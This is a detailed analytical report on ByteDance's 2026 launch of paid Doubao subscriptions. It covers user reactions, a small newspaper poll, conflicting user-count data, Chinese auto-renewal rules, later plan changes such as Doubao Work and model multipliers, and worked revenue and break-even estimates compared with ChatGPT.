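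In its statement of 3 June, ByteDance finally told users which features were free. The company used the same statement to introduce the paid plans and to deny a rumour, by then circulating, that it was making the free version worse. When Sixth Tone asked for an interview later that month, ByteDance referred the magazine to the statement.

Volcano Engine's Tan Dai spoke about charging for Doubao on 23 June, the day before sales began. IT News' *Doubao AI Will Remain Free for Everyday Users* called his answer unequivocal, but Tan qualified it twice, saying that Doubao was outside Volcano Engine's business and that it would remain free "to my knowledge". He also mentioned the coming professional edition, but anyone who saw only the words "Doubao will remain free" could have felt misled a day later, when a version of Doubao went on sale for up to 500 yuan a month. Saying "the basic version will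 remain free" would have been safer.

### Objections and replies

Users first complained about the price. On 4 May, some on Weibo called the plans too expensive, and others said they would switch to one of the many free chatbots. In late April, DeepSeek had announced steep cuts to its prices for developers. The cuts didn't affect people using DeepSeek's free app, but they made it harder to argue that AI was bound to become more expensive.

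The South Korean news agency Newspim reported on 7 May that many users also thought the prices were too high while Doubao still made mistakes. Global Times reported that accuracy and price were again the two main complaints on launch day.

In its early messages, ByteDance addressed the fear of losing free features but not errors. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued in a commentary carried by 环球网 in June that a paid subscription creates a contract, so a provider should be open about the performance it promises and take responsibility for factual errors and faulty reasoning. The paper supported charging in principle, provided that paid plans added to what users already had and took nothing away.

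Despite the complaint about accuracy, a blogger whom TMTPost calls Qi Xuan found Doubao's professional edition more accurate than the free version, at least for collecting articles. She reviews competitors' articles every two weeks, and the free version had sometimes collected the wrong number of them. She bought the 68-yuan plan on launch day. The professional edition searched several sources at once and finished in a fraction of the time, and she found no mistakes or omissions when she checked its lists by hand. However, a list of articles is easier to check than a market forecast.

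Sixth Tone reported that one of the most-liked comments on Weibo called charging "understandable" if the service was exceptional, while another popular one read "I will uninstall it for good". He Xin, the former ByteDance intern, thought it fair to charge people with demanding needs. She didn't plan to subscribe because the free version did most of what she needed, and she used ChatGPT for advanced writing.

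Liu Dingding, an industry analyst who also produces content for a living, told Global Times that he would spend from a few hundred to several thousand yuan on Doubao's advanced functions because they were worth far more to him than that. He expected only a small percentage of users to do the same. Liu is not a typical customer, since he had defended the plan as a commentator since May, but his reasoning is similar to that of the online seller who expected to earn back ten times the price of her subscription.

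Qi Tao, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that if the most powerful tools move behind a paywall, richer people will use them for more creative and better-paid work while poorer people fall further behind. Doubao's free office tasks and student discount reduce this problem, but a low-paid worker who isn't a student gets only the free tasks.

The Weibo topic drew 370 million views and 147,000 discussions, or about one discussion for every 2,500 views. These totals are good evidence that the news spread widely, but not of what Doubao's users thought, since the few people who comment are probably more annoyed than most.

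### The Beijing News poll

The Beijing News, a daily paper, asked 25 people in May whether they would pay for Doubao. They included company employees, independent developers, students and retirees.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would not pay | 20 | 80% |
| Would pay | 2 | 8% |
| Depends on what Doubao can do | 3 | 12% |

One of the 20 who refused mainly used foreign models. The other 19 were Doubao users with little need for help with code.

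Although 20 of the 25 people polled refused to pay, a subscription business can do well with a far smaller share of buyers than this poll found. If 8 per cent of the 345 million people who used Doubao in March had taken the cheapest plan, ByteDance would have had 27.6 million subscribers paying almost 1.9 billion yuan a month. That is nearly twice the 990 million yuan that the whole app may cost to run.

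The poll can't support that optimistic reading either. With a random sample of 25, two positive answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1 and 26 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence interval. Nothing suggests that the newspaper chose people at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. A sample this small is also nearly useless for measuring rare behaviour. If exactly 1 per cent of users were willing to subscribe, 78 per cent of random samples of 25 would contain no willing person at all:

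0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

The three who said it depended on what Doubao could do arguably gave the most sensible answer, since ByteDance had published the price of the plans but not what they included.

### The 6.1 million users missing in May

On 3 June the tracking firm Aicpb.com reported that Doubao had lost 6.07 million monthly users in May, a fall of 1.81 per cent and its first on record. Lv wrote that speculation about charging had triggered the drop. PR Times' *China's AI App 'Doubao' Loses 6 Million Users After Announcing Paid Version* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency, quoted Aicpb.com's founder, Li Bangzhu, as saying that the decline was worrying and the charge might be premature.

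The record 382 million users in June comes from QuestMobile, which counts users differently from the firm whose data showed this drop. Many articles then compared the two figures as if Doubao had lost 6 million users and regained them all.

| Monthly users (million) | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aicpb.com | – | 336 | 330 | – |
| QuestMobile | 345 | – | 368.5 | 382.3 |

The April figure comes from Cheng Zi. QuestMobile's May figure follows from its report that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June, which TechNode (2026) cited on 14 July. By QuestMobile's count, Doubao gained about 23.5 million users between March and May, or nearly 12 million a month, and grew slightly faster in June.

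The two firms could both be right about the direction in May if QuestMobile's April figure was higher than 368.5 million. Doubao would then have gained more than 23 million users in April and lost some of them in May, which is possible but not very likely. The firms' totals for May are 38 million apart, more than six times the reported loss. A constant difference in method wouldn't hide a trend, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on a change of under 2 per cent in one firm's estimates.

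The timing also makes the notice unlikely to explain the whole fall. A person who used Doubao on 2 May, read about the prices on 4 May and deleted the app would still count as a monthly user for May. People who left over the charge would mostly be missing from June's figures, but QuestMobile's June figure was a record.

Asia Business Daily's *"Free, But Betrayed"... User Exodus Over Rumors Surrounding China's Top AI 'Dobao'* has the same problem. It linked the loss to rumours that ByteDance would make the free version worse, and described people asking online for free alternatives and posting proof that they had switched. Some users evidently left, but ByteDance was still answering those rumours in June, so they may have had little effect on the May total.

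Doubao's user count could have fallen by 6.07 million in May even if no one had objected to the price. Its Spring Festival Gala campaign had brought in new users, and many people who try an app during a holiday promotion later stop using it. If, for illustration, one in ten of April's 336 million users didn't come back in May, Doubao needed 33.6 million new or returning users to stay level. A shortfall of 18 per cent in those arrivals would have produced the whole loss. Such a shortfall is plausible because ByteDance had reportedly cut its promotional spending on Doubao at the start of the year.

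Free chatbots lose users too. DeepSeek, which had not charged consumers, had 20.3 per cent fewer monthly users in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to the QuestMobile figures in Caixin.

Li Bangzhu saw Qwen's growth as a threat. Qwen gained more than 13 million users in May by Aicpb.com's count, and he argued that a company that charges first gives its rivals the initiative while users can still switch easily. But Qwen gained twice as many users as Doubao lost, so most of its new users must have come from elsewhere, and many people use more than one chatbot. Alibaba also connected Qwen to Taobao that month, which gave shoppers a new reason to open it. QuestMobile's figures show almost no growth for Qwen, from 166 million users in March to 167.2 million in June.

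Switching may be harder than Li Bangzhu suggests. Li Si, the student who complained about Doubao's memory, told Sixth Tone that she would find another chatbot if Doubao started charging, but that she worried more about the time and effort of getting used to a new tool than about the fee.

The figures therefore don't show that Doubao lost users because of the announcement. It may have lost some, but too few to stop the app from growing by QuestMobile's count. To measure the effect, ByteDance would have to check its own daily data for a sudden rise in deletions after 4 May and see whether those users returned. It would also help to know the age and habits of the people who left. Losing a million office workers, who are among the likeliest subscribers, would matter far more than losing a million people who opened Doubao once a month.

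### Publishing a price before the product

Publishing the plans early let ByteDance hear the main objections before it had paying customers, and it gave people who subscribed in June advance notice. The company may also have used the time to change the offer, since basic slide-making turned out to be free. It kept the prices the same despite complaints about them.

The drawback was that for a month users knew the prices they might have to pay without knowing what they might lose. Sixth Tone found critics asking whether the plans just repackaged old free features, and ByteDance could not easily dispel that suspicion without a product to show. Rivals also got seven weeks' warning of its prices.

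Announcing a finished product lets people test the claims. On 24 June a sceptical user could run a few office tasks for free and decide whether more were worth 68 yuan. Even so, the same complaints about price and accuracy returned that day. A finished product doesn't guarantee sales either. Baidu's subscription came with a new model that people could use at once, and it still failed.

A company in ByteDance's position would do better to wait to announce the charge until it can publish the price together with a list of what stays free. It can do this before the software is finished, as long as it has decided which features will be paid. If it has to register prices with an app store earlier, it should have the list ready for when someone notices them.

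### What the law requires of automatic renewals

ByteDance's monthly prices apply to subscriptions that renew automatically, and Chinese law treats these as a risk to consumers because people forget about them. The main rule is Article 18 of the Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Online Transactions, which the national market regulator has enforced since May 2021. A seller must:

- draw the customer's attention to the automatic renewal in a conspicuous way before the service starts, and leave the choice to the customer;
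- give another conspicuous notice five days before each renewal;
- provide an obvious and simple way to cancel or change the subscription at any time, without unreasonable fees.

Someone who started a monthly plan on 24 June, for example, should have received a reminder by 19 July. The State Council's *Implementation Regulations* (2024) for the consumer protection law repeat the duty to give notice before purchase and before renewal. They rank above the regulator's measures but don't specify how many days before renewal the notice is due.

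If no other law sets a penalty, a company that breaks Article 18 faces an order to correct the problem and a possible fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. The maximum fine equals about 441 monthly payments for Doubao's standard plan, so refunds and bad publicity are a greater risk for a large company.

Courts have had to decide what "conspicuous" means. A guideline on automatic renewals from Shenzhen's market regulator collects several of their rulings. In 2025 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to refund all of a customer's automatic charges because it had mentioned renewal in small grey type and assumed consent. The company had also sent later reminders only to a hard-to-find inbox inside the app. In a Shanghai case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model in March 2026, a video company's text message failed to arrive and the company didn't try to reach the customer another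 way. The court made the company pay interest on the money it had taken.

In 2021, the Beijing Internet Court found that Amazon had committed fraud by hiding that a free Prime trial would turn into a paid membership. Amazon had to refund the customer 476 yuan and pay three times that amount in damages.

The Shenzhen guideline is nonbinding and covers only businesses in that city, but it is a useful checklist for a product with as many older users as Doubao. It recommends large-type or spoken notices when people over 60 sign up, and a text message or phone call before each charge. It also recommends quick refunds for people who subscribed by mistake or never used the service.

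Reports on Doubao's launch covered prices and features in detail but not its reminders, cancellation steps or refund terms, so they don't show whether ByteDance follows these rules. Before paying, a buyer can check whether the renewal date and amount appear next to the payment button, and where to cancel. People who subscribe through Apple cancel in their Apple account settings. Deleting the app does not end the subscription.

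Refunds and cancellations don't appear to have become a public issue. Of the three early subscribers TMTPost profiled, one found the price painful and another complained about her allowance, but none mentioned trouble cancelling or getting a refund. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first monthly renewals didn't come until late July and the first yearly subscriptions run until June 2027.

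Renewal rules also affect how a company can change a plan after people have bought it. China Daily reports that new rules on platform pricing, in force since 10 April 2026, cover automatic renewals. Under the more specific Shenzhen guideline, a company should give at least 15 days' notice of a change in price or benefits, explain the reason, and get the customer's express consent before charging more or providing less. Cutting an AI subscription's monthly allowance while keeping the same price would be a reduction in benefits, but customers would find it hard to prove if they had never known the allowance's size.

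## Changing the paid plans after launch

In the five months after subscriptions went on sale, ByteDance gave people a lot of free use, moved office work into a separate product and let people choose its rivals' models. It doesn't seem to have changed the 68-yuan price of the standard plan, but it greatly changed how much work an allowance could cover.

### Free trials and giveaways

| Who could claim it | What they got free | Announced |
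|---|---|---|
| Owners of the Doubao phone | Use of the professional edition until the end of 2026 | 26 June |
| New users of Doubao Work on a computer | 30 days of a subscription | 25 August |
| Verified university students | Three months of a subscription | 31 August |
| Doctors and nurses | Six months of Doubao Work | 1 December |
| Companies | 14 days' use of an "AI colleague" | 3 December |

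Trials let people find out for themselves how much work the unpublished allowances covered.

Doubao introduced the student offer at the start of the university year, according to 站长之家's *豆包推出开学季学生优惠 大学生可免费领取3个月专业版订阅*. Students kept their 38-yuan price and got 2.5 times the ordinary free allowance, about half the minimum that the standard plan promises. That allowance may have been enough for many students, so the offer probably did more to form habits than to sell subscriptions. Students had to link a Douyin account to prove their status, and most claimed the offer in Doubao's desktop app, where office tasks run.

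Doctors and nurses got the longest fixed-length offer. IT之家 reported that it came with a medical workbench for searching the literature, checking clinical evidence, teaching, and writing material for patients. ByteDance is building the workbench's database with two medical publishers, the Chinese Medical Association's journal house and the People's Medical Publishing House. Better sources are a sensible response to complaints about Doubao's accuracy, but ByteDance would need to test the answers to know whether they had improved.

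The AI colleague is an agent that a team shares in Feishu, ByteDance's office software, where it has its own name, department and manager. More than a thousand companies had connected to it by 3 December, according to IT之家. A company has to fit such an agent into its approvals and business systems, so 14 days may be too short for a proper trial.

### Moving office work to Doubao Work

On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, which does much the same job as the professional edition's office task mode but is more closely linked to a company's own information. People could download it separately or use it inside the latest Doubao desktop app, according to 站长之家's *字节跳动发布全新Agent产品与品牌“豆包工作”*. Users who sign in with a Feishu account can let it read the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars they already have permission to see. It can also keep working on a cloud computer after they switch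 off their own.

Another new feature saves computing power by letting users select part of a document, spreadsheet or slide and have Doubao Work change only that part. Regenerating a 20-page presentation to correct one heading would waste most of the tokens and might introduce mistakes on the other pages.

ByteDance had commercial reasons to separate office work from the chatbot. Lv reports that the big Chinese internet companies turned to office products after their expensive New Year campaigns brought only brief increases in traffic. Tencent's adjusted operating profit was 75.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and would have been 84.4 billion without five new AI products. A separate brand may also help ByteDance reach people who think of Doubao as a toy.

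Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy was already a strong competitor. It received 21 million visits in June and was the most used in China, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026). Demand from companies is also uncertain. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies were not yet fully used to paying for online software, and that they buy it to cut costs rather than to experiment.

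The launch was part of a larger reorganisation. In July ByteDance had merged Feishu's product team with Doubao and moved its enterprise sales to Volcano Engine, Caixin reported. The teams behind the coding tool Trae and the agent-building platform Coze followed in August.

### What existing subscribers could expect

A subscriber who paid 5,088 yuan for a year of the premium plan on 24 June still had ten months left when Doubao Work appeared. ByteDance told Caixin that the reorganisation would preserve existing users' rights and services, but that left unclear whether the subscriber's allowance would also work in the new product, or whether office task mode would keep improving in the old one.

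Some prices are also unclear. At launch, ByteDance had announced a trial of Doubao Work but no price for using it after the trial, according to eWeek. The table gives the latest information on each plan.

| Buyer | Plan | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Professional edition, standard | 68 yuan a month on 31 August, or 38 for students |
| Individual | Professional edition, enhanced and premium | 200 and 500 yuan in June; not confirmed since |
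| Individual | Doubao Work | A "standard plan" existed by November; price not confirmed |
| Team or company | Doubao Work team and enterprise subscriptions | Not confirmed |

ByteDance was therefore still selling the professional edition six days after it launched Doubao Work. The two products probably share a subscription, since people can open Doubao Work inside the Doubao desktop app and both have a standard plan. This is an inference, so buyers should check the subscription page in the app before paying for either.

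ByteDance was much more specific with Coze's business customers. In a notice reported by IT之家 on 4 November, it said it would stop selling Coze's enterprise plans to new customers on 30 November while it prepared replacements. Existing customers can keep using the current enterprise plans until their contracts end, but no later than 31 December 2027. Some older plans end a year earlier, and ByteDance will automatically refund any unused time. A similar notice with dates and refund terms would have answered most of Doubao subscribers' questions.

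### Choosing a model

Doubao Work originally ran only on ByteDance's own Doubao 2.1 Lite and Doubao 2.1 Pro. On 29 October ByteDance added three outside models for team and enterprise customers: Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, GLM 5.3 from Zhipu and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Companies pay for them with the "AI points" already in their accounts and don't need a contract with each developer. Administrators can decide which employees, departments or groups may use each model, according to 凤凰网's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026).

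ByteDance extended the choice to other users on 12 November. IT之家 described a system that works roughly like this:

1. The user leaves the model setting on automatic or picks a model herself. The automatic setting chooses a model to suit the size of the task and charges nothing for small, simple ones.
2. Next to each model she sees a consumption multiplier. A lower multiplier means that the same task uses less of her allowance.
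3. If she works during certain hours on working days or holidays, models in the promotion use up less of the allowance than usual.
4. Doubao Work carries out the task and deducts the adjusted amount.

ByteDance also temporarily lowered the multipliers for the two light models, Doubao 2.1 Lite and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Press reports don't give the full list of multipliers or the discount hours, so users have to look for them in the app.

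Multipliers let ByteDance add an expensive model without raising everyone's price or cutting everyone's allowance. If every task counted the same, most people would choose the strongest model even to tidy up a shopping list, so offering several models under one allowance would be expensive.

Offering rivals' models gives subscribers less reason to leave, because someone who prefers Kimi for financial research can now use it without cancelling Doubao. Subscribers may also avoid a shortage at Moonshot, which apologised for restricting Kimi K3.1 Pro three days before ByteDance offered the model to companies. Doubao Work could still face the same shortage, depending on whose servers run the model, which ByteDance's announcement did not make clear.

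### How a multiplier changes what a plan covers

Suppose a plan includes 10,000 credits a month, and a market report uses 500 credits on a model with a multiplier of 1. These numbers are invented, as are the multipliers below except for 0.01, which ByteDance was using for its two discounted models by late November. The number of reports is then:

10,000 ÷ (500 × multiplier)

| Model | Multiplier | Credits per report | Reports per month |
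|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.5 | 750 | 13 |
| Medium | 1 | 500 | 20 |
| Light, normal rate | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Light, promotional rate | 0.01 | 5 | 2,000 |

Most people would do best to use both models. Eight reports generated with the strong model would use 6,000 credits, and the remaining 4,000 would cover 40 reports with the light model at its normal rate.

With a 30 per cent discount during quiet hours, a report written with the strong model would use 525 credits, so the plan would cover 19 reports rather than 13. The discount also benefits ByteDance by moving some jobs away from its busiest hours. It suits long jobs that can run on a cloud computer while the user does something else.

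A low multiplier doesn't always make a model cheaper to use. At the normal rate in this example, seven attempts on the light model would cost 700 credits, less than one attempt on the strong model. But the user would have to read seven reports to find a good one, and her time is probably worth more than the credits.

Multipliers also make it easier for ByteDance to reduce what a plan is worth. If it raised the medium model's multiplier from 1 to 1.25, the same 10,000 credits would cover 16 reports instead of 20, with no change to the price or the advertised allowance. That would arguably still be a reduction in benefits under the Shenzhen guideline. Ending a promotion is easier to defend if the company stated the normal rate and the end date at the start.

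### What tasks cost in practice

*豆包工作下调多款模型消耗倍率，超八成日常任务免费用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the 0.01 multiplier and the results of a test of 50 office tasks, including financial research, slides, data processing and app development.

| Model | Average cost per task (yuan) | Tasks that 68 yuan would cover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.065 | About 1,046 |
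| GLM 5.3 | 3.134 | 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.990 | 17 |

The last column assumes that a subscriber's allowance is worth exactly what she pays, which may not be true. Seventeen tasks a month is less than one per working day, and close to the sixteen agent tasks that 68 yuan would buy on Doubao 2.1 Pro at list prices.

More than 88 per cent of the tests on DeepSeek's model cost nothing, which lowers its average cost to 6.5 fen. If each of the 50 tasks ran once, at most six cost anything, and those averaged at least 54 fen. This is still cheap, but a user with unusually large tasks may pay much more than the average.

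These results call for some caution because DoNews does not name the tester or say how good the finished work was. The results also leave out Doubao 2.1 Pro, the model ByteDance built its paid plans on. TMTPost published a shorter item under the same headline a day earlier, so both outlets probably used the same promotional material. Their claim that more than 80 per cent of everyday office tasks are free is plausible for light work, but it depends heavily on which tasks count as everyday.

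According to the DoNews article, Doubao Work cost a tenth as much as similar products when running DeepSeek's model, and 50 to 70 per cent as much with the other two. Such differences are possible even with the same model, because one product may reuse more stored text, write shorter answers or stop the model from reasoning longer than necessary. Nobody can check the comparison without the names of the competing products.

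### Earning an allowance by signing in

Users can also collect free credits by opening Doubao Work every day. They get 200 a day and 400 on Mondays. DoNews put the total after 30 days at 8,800, close to a month's allowance on the standard plan. The daily credits add up to 6,800 or 7,000, depending on whether the 30 days include four or five Mondays, so the rest presumably comes from a bonus.

This is a rare clue to the size of the paid allowance. If the standard plan includes about 9,000 credits and still costs 68 yuan, each credit costs about three quarters of a fen, and the credits from a normal day's sign-in are worth about 1.5 yuan. At the average credit use in the test, one task on Kimi K3.1 Pro would take nearly three days of credits.

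Sign-in credits work a little like supermarket coupons, which people with more time than money collect to avoid paying full price. But if it takes only a few seconds a day to earn almost a whole standard plan, many potential subscribers will do that instead. ByteDance may have accepted the loss to get people into the habit of using Doubao Work, which had passed 8 million daily users by mid-November.

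The free credits and discounts also changed the main reason to subscribe. In June it was to run more tasks. By November people could run many light tasks free or almost free, so a paid allowance was most useful for long jobs on stronger models. That is closer to ByteDance's original stated aim of charging for complex, valuable work.

### Xiaodou and the same three prices

On 24 November ByteDance began testing another app, Xiaodou (小豆, "little bean"), with people who had an invitation code. Xiaodou is a personal assistant that can act without a new request each time. In ByteDance's demonstration, it estimated when a user's cat food would run out, offered to order more and placed the order once the user agreed, according to 紫牛新闻's *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026). It can also phone a restaurant to ask about a table.

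Its App Store page listed a free plan and three subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, 站长之家 reported. The plans have the same Chinese names and the same monthly and yearly prices as the professional edition's plans at launch. Invited users got some free credits and could earn more by inviting friends.

It is unclear from reports on the test whether one subscription covers both apps. The matching names and prices suggest that it might, since ByteDance could recognise the same account in each, but Xiaodou is a separate app with its own list of subscriptions. If people had to pay twice, the standard plan would cost 136 yuan a month in total and the premium plan 1,000 yuan. Before buying another plan, Doubao subscribers can check whether their existing one appears when they sign in to Xiaodou with the same account.

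The question may matter less later, since ByteDance plans to bring Xiaodou's abilities into the main Doubao app. The company gave no date for this or for ending the invitation system, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

An assistant that works in the background also needs a different kind of limit. If it checked a product's price every 15 minutes, it would make 2,880 checks in a 30-day month, even if the user never opened the app. Xiaodou users can change or pause such jobs on a "tasks" page, but before paying they would need to know how much of their allowance each job uses.

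## Measuring whether the subscriptions work

By early December 2026, five months after the plans went on sale, ByteDance did not appear to have published how many people paid for Doubao or how much they paid. Forecasts, a few interviews and results from related products suggest what the subscriptions would have to achieve, but not how close they have come.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it answers | What can distort it |
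|---|---|---|
| Number of payers | How many people find a plan worth buying | Free trials, and people who subscribe in two apps |
| Conversion rate | How large a share of users that is | Counting users by the day, week or month |
| Renewals | Whether people still want the plan after using it | Yearly plans, which don't come up for renewal until June 2027 |
| Income per payer after store fees | How much of the price ByteDance keeps | Student prices, yearly discounts and the mix of plans |
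| Cost of serving a payer | Whether a subscription makes or loses money | Using list prices instead of actual costs |

The first measure, the number of subscribers, needs a careful definition. Students who claimed three free months on 31 August paid nothing until the end of November, but an October count of subscribers would have included them. The new assistant app Xiaodou sells plans with the same names and prices as Doubao's, 站长之家 reported, so ByteDance might count some people twice if it added the two apps' subscribers together.

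The last two measures are best read together. If an app store kept 30 per cent of a 68-yuan payment, ByteDance would receive 47.60 yuan. If each task cost ByteDance 4.20 yuan, the list price of the agent task in the earlier example, a subscriber could run 11 tasks a month before costing more than that. If ByteDance's real cost were only 30 per cent of the list price, the limit would be 37 tasks. People who pay on a computer may bypass the app store, so ByteDance would keep more of the fee.

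A conversion rate also depends on which users the company counts as potential customers. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that paying users would probably be concentrated among people with a real need for productivity tools. Three million paying users would be 0.8 per cent of Doubao's monthly users in June. If only 40 million of those monthly users did office work with the chatbot, the same three million would be 7.5 per cent of the plans' intended customers. ByteDance can calculate both rates, and the second would be more useful for deciding whether to improve the product or look for more customers.

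### Why renewals matter more than launch sales

Small differences in monthly renewal rates add up quickly. The table tracks people who start the standard plan on monthly payments, assuming the same share of remaining subscribers renews each month.

| Share who renew each month | Still paying in the twelfth month | Average income per person in the first year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 625 |
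| 90% | 31% | 488 |
| 80% | 9% | 317 |

At 80 per cent, ByteDance would need about 54 per cent more new subscribers than at 90 per cent to earn the same amount. It would earn more from a yearly plan, at 688 yuan, than from the average monthly subscriber in any of these rows, which is a good reason to offer the yearly discount.

Renewal rates usually change over time because many people cancel after the first month, and those who remain tend to stay longer. A company should therefore track each month's new subscribers separately. ByteDance could compare people who paid from the first day with those who started on a free trial, since a trial can attract many subscribers who never renew.

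### What revenue figures reveal

App-store estimates are often the first outside evidence of how an app is selling, but the latest ones for Chinese AI apps cover the first quarter of 2026, before Doubao had paid plans. Doubao led China's iOS market in downloads and active users that quarter, while another ByteDance app, Maoxiang (猫箱), led in revenue, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in Huxiu's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026).

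Doubao's record number of users in June is little help in judging its subscriptions, because an app's revenue can rise while its user numbers fall. This happened in 2025 to Maoxiang, an app for creating AI characters and talking to them, partly because it charged for more things. Maoxiang has had between one and two million monthly users for most of its life, yet it has earned more than $22 million from purchases on iOS alone. Most of that came from small top-ups, starting at 1 yuan, rather than memberships.

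Any later app-store estimate for Doubao would probably be too low. Sensor Tower's iOS figures leave out Android, as they did for Baidu's Ernie Bot. Many Doubao subscribers also have a reason to pay on a computer, because the office tasks run there.

ByteDance's total AI revenue is too broad to show how well the subscriptions are doing. *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was earning about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese company had disclosed. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) described the same figure as the yearly revenue rate of the large-model business. Both articles appeared at the end of July, when Doubao had been selling subscriptions for only five weeks, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

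### The outside forecasts

The simplest forecast assumes that 1 per cent of users pay for the standard plan. With the 336 million monthly users that Aicpb.com counted in April, the income would be:

336 million × 1% × 68 yuan = 228 million yuan a month

That is about 2.7 billion yuan a year. Huxiu's *豆包收费，别掉进Grok的坑里* (2026) estimated nearly 3 billion, evidently starting from QuestMobile's figure of 345 million users. Both estimates assume every subscriber pays the full monthly price for a whole year. If every subscriber in the first estimate took a yearly plan instead, the total would fall to 2.3 billion.

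According to TMTPost, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that subscriptions would bring in $101 million to $1.5 billion a year. It assumed that Doubao would have 345 million to 525 million monthly users and that 0.3 to 3 per cent of users would pay.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 345 million | 525 million |
| Conversion rate | 0.3% | 3% |
| Payers | 1.04 million | 15.75 million |
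| Income a year | $101 million | $1.5 billion |
| Income per payer a year | $98 | $95 |

The last row is close to the price of one yearly standard plan, about $101 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The bank's result is therefore what ByteDance would earn if almost everyone chose the cheapest plan and paid yearly. Some subscribers have chosen a more expensive plan. If one in ten took the yearly enhanced plan, the average payment would rise 20 per cent, from 688 to 824 yuan.

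The high case is about 15 times the low one, mostly because it assumes a conversion rate ten times higher. The range is so wide mainly because little was known about that rate, but its extremes are still useful. The low case is about 1.9 million yuan a day, roughly twice what LatePost thought Doubao was earning in May. The high case is about 28 million a day, which is less than the 33 million that the app may cost to run.

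### How many subscribers would cover the cost

A break-even sum turns that comparison around by starting with the cost and working out how many people would have to pay:

daily cost × 30 ÷ 68 yuan = standard subscribers needed

The table applies this to several of the cost estimates, using QuestMobile's count of 382.3 million monthly users in June. The 50 million yuan a day is a round number within LatePost's "tens of millions". The 82 million comes from DoNews, which estimated from token use that computing may cost more than 30 billion yuan a year.

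| Assumed cost per day (million yuan) | Basis | Subscribers needed (million) | Share of monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Xsignal | 9.7 | 2.5% |
| 33 | LatePost's comparison with Seedance | 14.6 | 3.8% |
| 50 | Round figure | 22.1 | 5.8% |
| 82 | DoNews, from token use | 36.2 | 9.5% |
| 130 | Brokerages' lower figure | 57.4 | 15.0% |

The higher cost figures probably overstate the cost of the chatbot alone, but the calculation leaves out several things that make it harder to break even. For example, if costs are 50 million yuan a day, a 30 per cent app store fee on every payment would raise the number of subscribers needed from 22 million to 31.5 million.

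Subscribers also create new costs. If each of them ran six office tasks a month at 4.20 yuan each, ByteDance would have only 22.40 yuan left from each fee after the store's share, and it would need 67 million subscribers. If the tasks cost 30 per cent of the list price, it would need 37 million. Student prices and yearly discounts would raise the number, and training new models and paying staff would add to the costs.

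The calculation also omits factors that would help ByteDance. If 80 per cent of subscribers took the standard plan, 15 per cent the enhanced plan and 5 per cent the premium plan, they would pay an average of 109.40 yuan a month. At that average, 13.7 million subscribers would cover 50 million yuan a day before fees and the cost of their tasks. The calculation leaves out Doubao's commission on shopping and any business that the free chatbot brings to ByteDance's other products.

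The paid plans are arguably worth having if they bring in more than they add to costs, even if they don't cover the whole cost of Doubao. ByteDance ran the free chatbot for almost three years without subscriptions and would presumably keep running it if nobody subscribed. A million subscribers who each left ByteDance with 40 yuan a month after added costs would contribute 40 million yuan a month, though that is only about 4 per cent of what the app may cost.

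### ChatGPT's conversion rate

ChatGPT is the obvious comparison because OpenAI has sold subscriptions since February 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, it had 55 million paying users, equal to 6.1 per cent of its average of about 905 million weekly users, according to figures from The Information relayed by Cheng Zi. Three months earlier, it had 47 million paying users. Cheng Zi attributes the increase to the cheaper ChatGPT Go plan.

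The number has since grown a lot. OpenAI disclosed on 2 December that more than 100 million people were paying, out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 8.3 per cent, but the new total combines individual subscribers with people whose employers pay, as IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) points out.

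In February, OpenAI announced separate counts of more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to the marketing news site Search Engine Land.

| Date | Who counts as a payer | Payers (million) | Weekly users (million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Consumers only | 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | Consumers and business users | 59 | 900 | 6.6% |
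| December 2026 | Consumers and business users | 100 | 1,200 | 8.3% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, and they show an increase from 6.6 to 8.3 per cent. Comparing December's total with February's consumer figure would overstate the rise by more than half. The rate had barely moved before 2026. IT之家 lists a media estimate of 15.5 million payers at the end of 2024, when ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, or 5.2 per cent.

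Revenue may not grow in proportion to the number of subscribers. OpenAI forecast that its $8 Go plan would help take it to 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. Before advertising, two and a half Go subscribers bring in as much as one subscriber on the $20 plan. OpenAI was also well short of that forecast in early December, even counting business users, unless "more than 100 million" greatly understated the total.

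Estimates of ChatGPT's subscription income need checking too. TMTPost cites an outside estimate of about $40 billion a year at the start of 2026. With 59 million payers, that would be $56 a month each, nearly three times the price of ChatGPT Plus. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's entire revenue was only about $10 billion a quarter when its finance chief discussed it late in the year, so the estimate for subscriptions alone can't be right.

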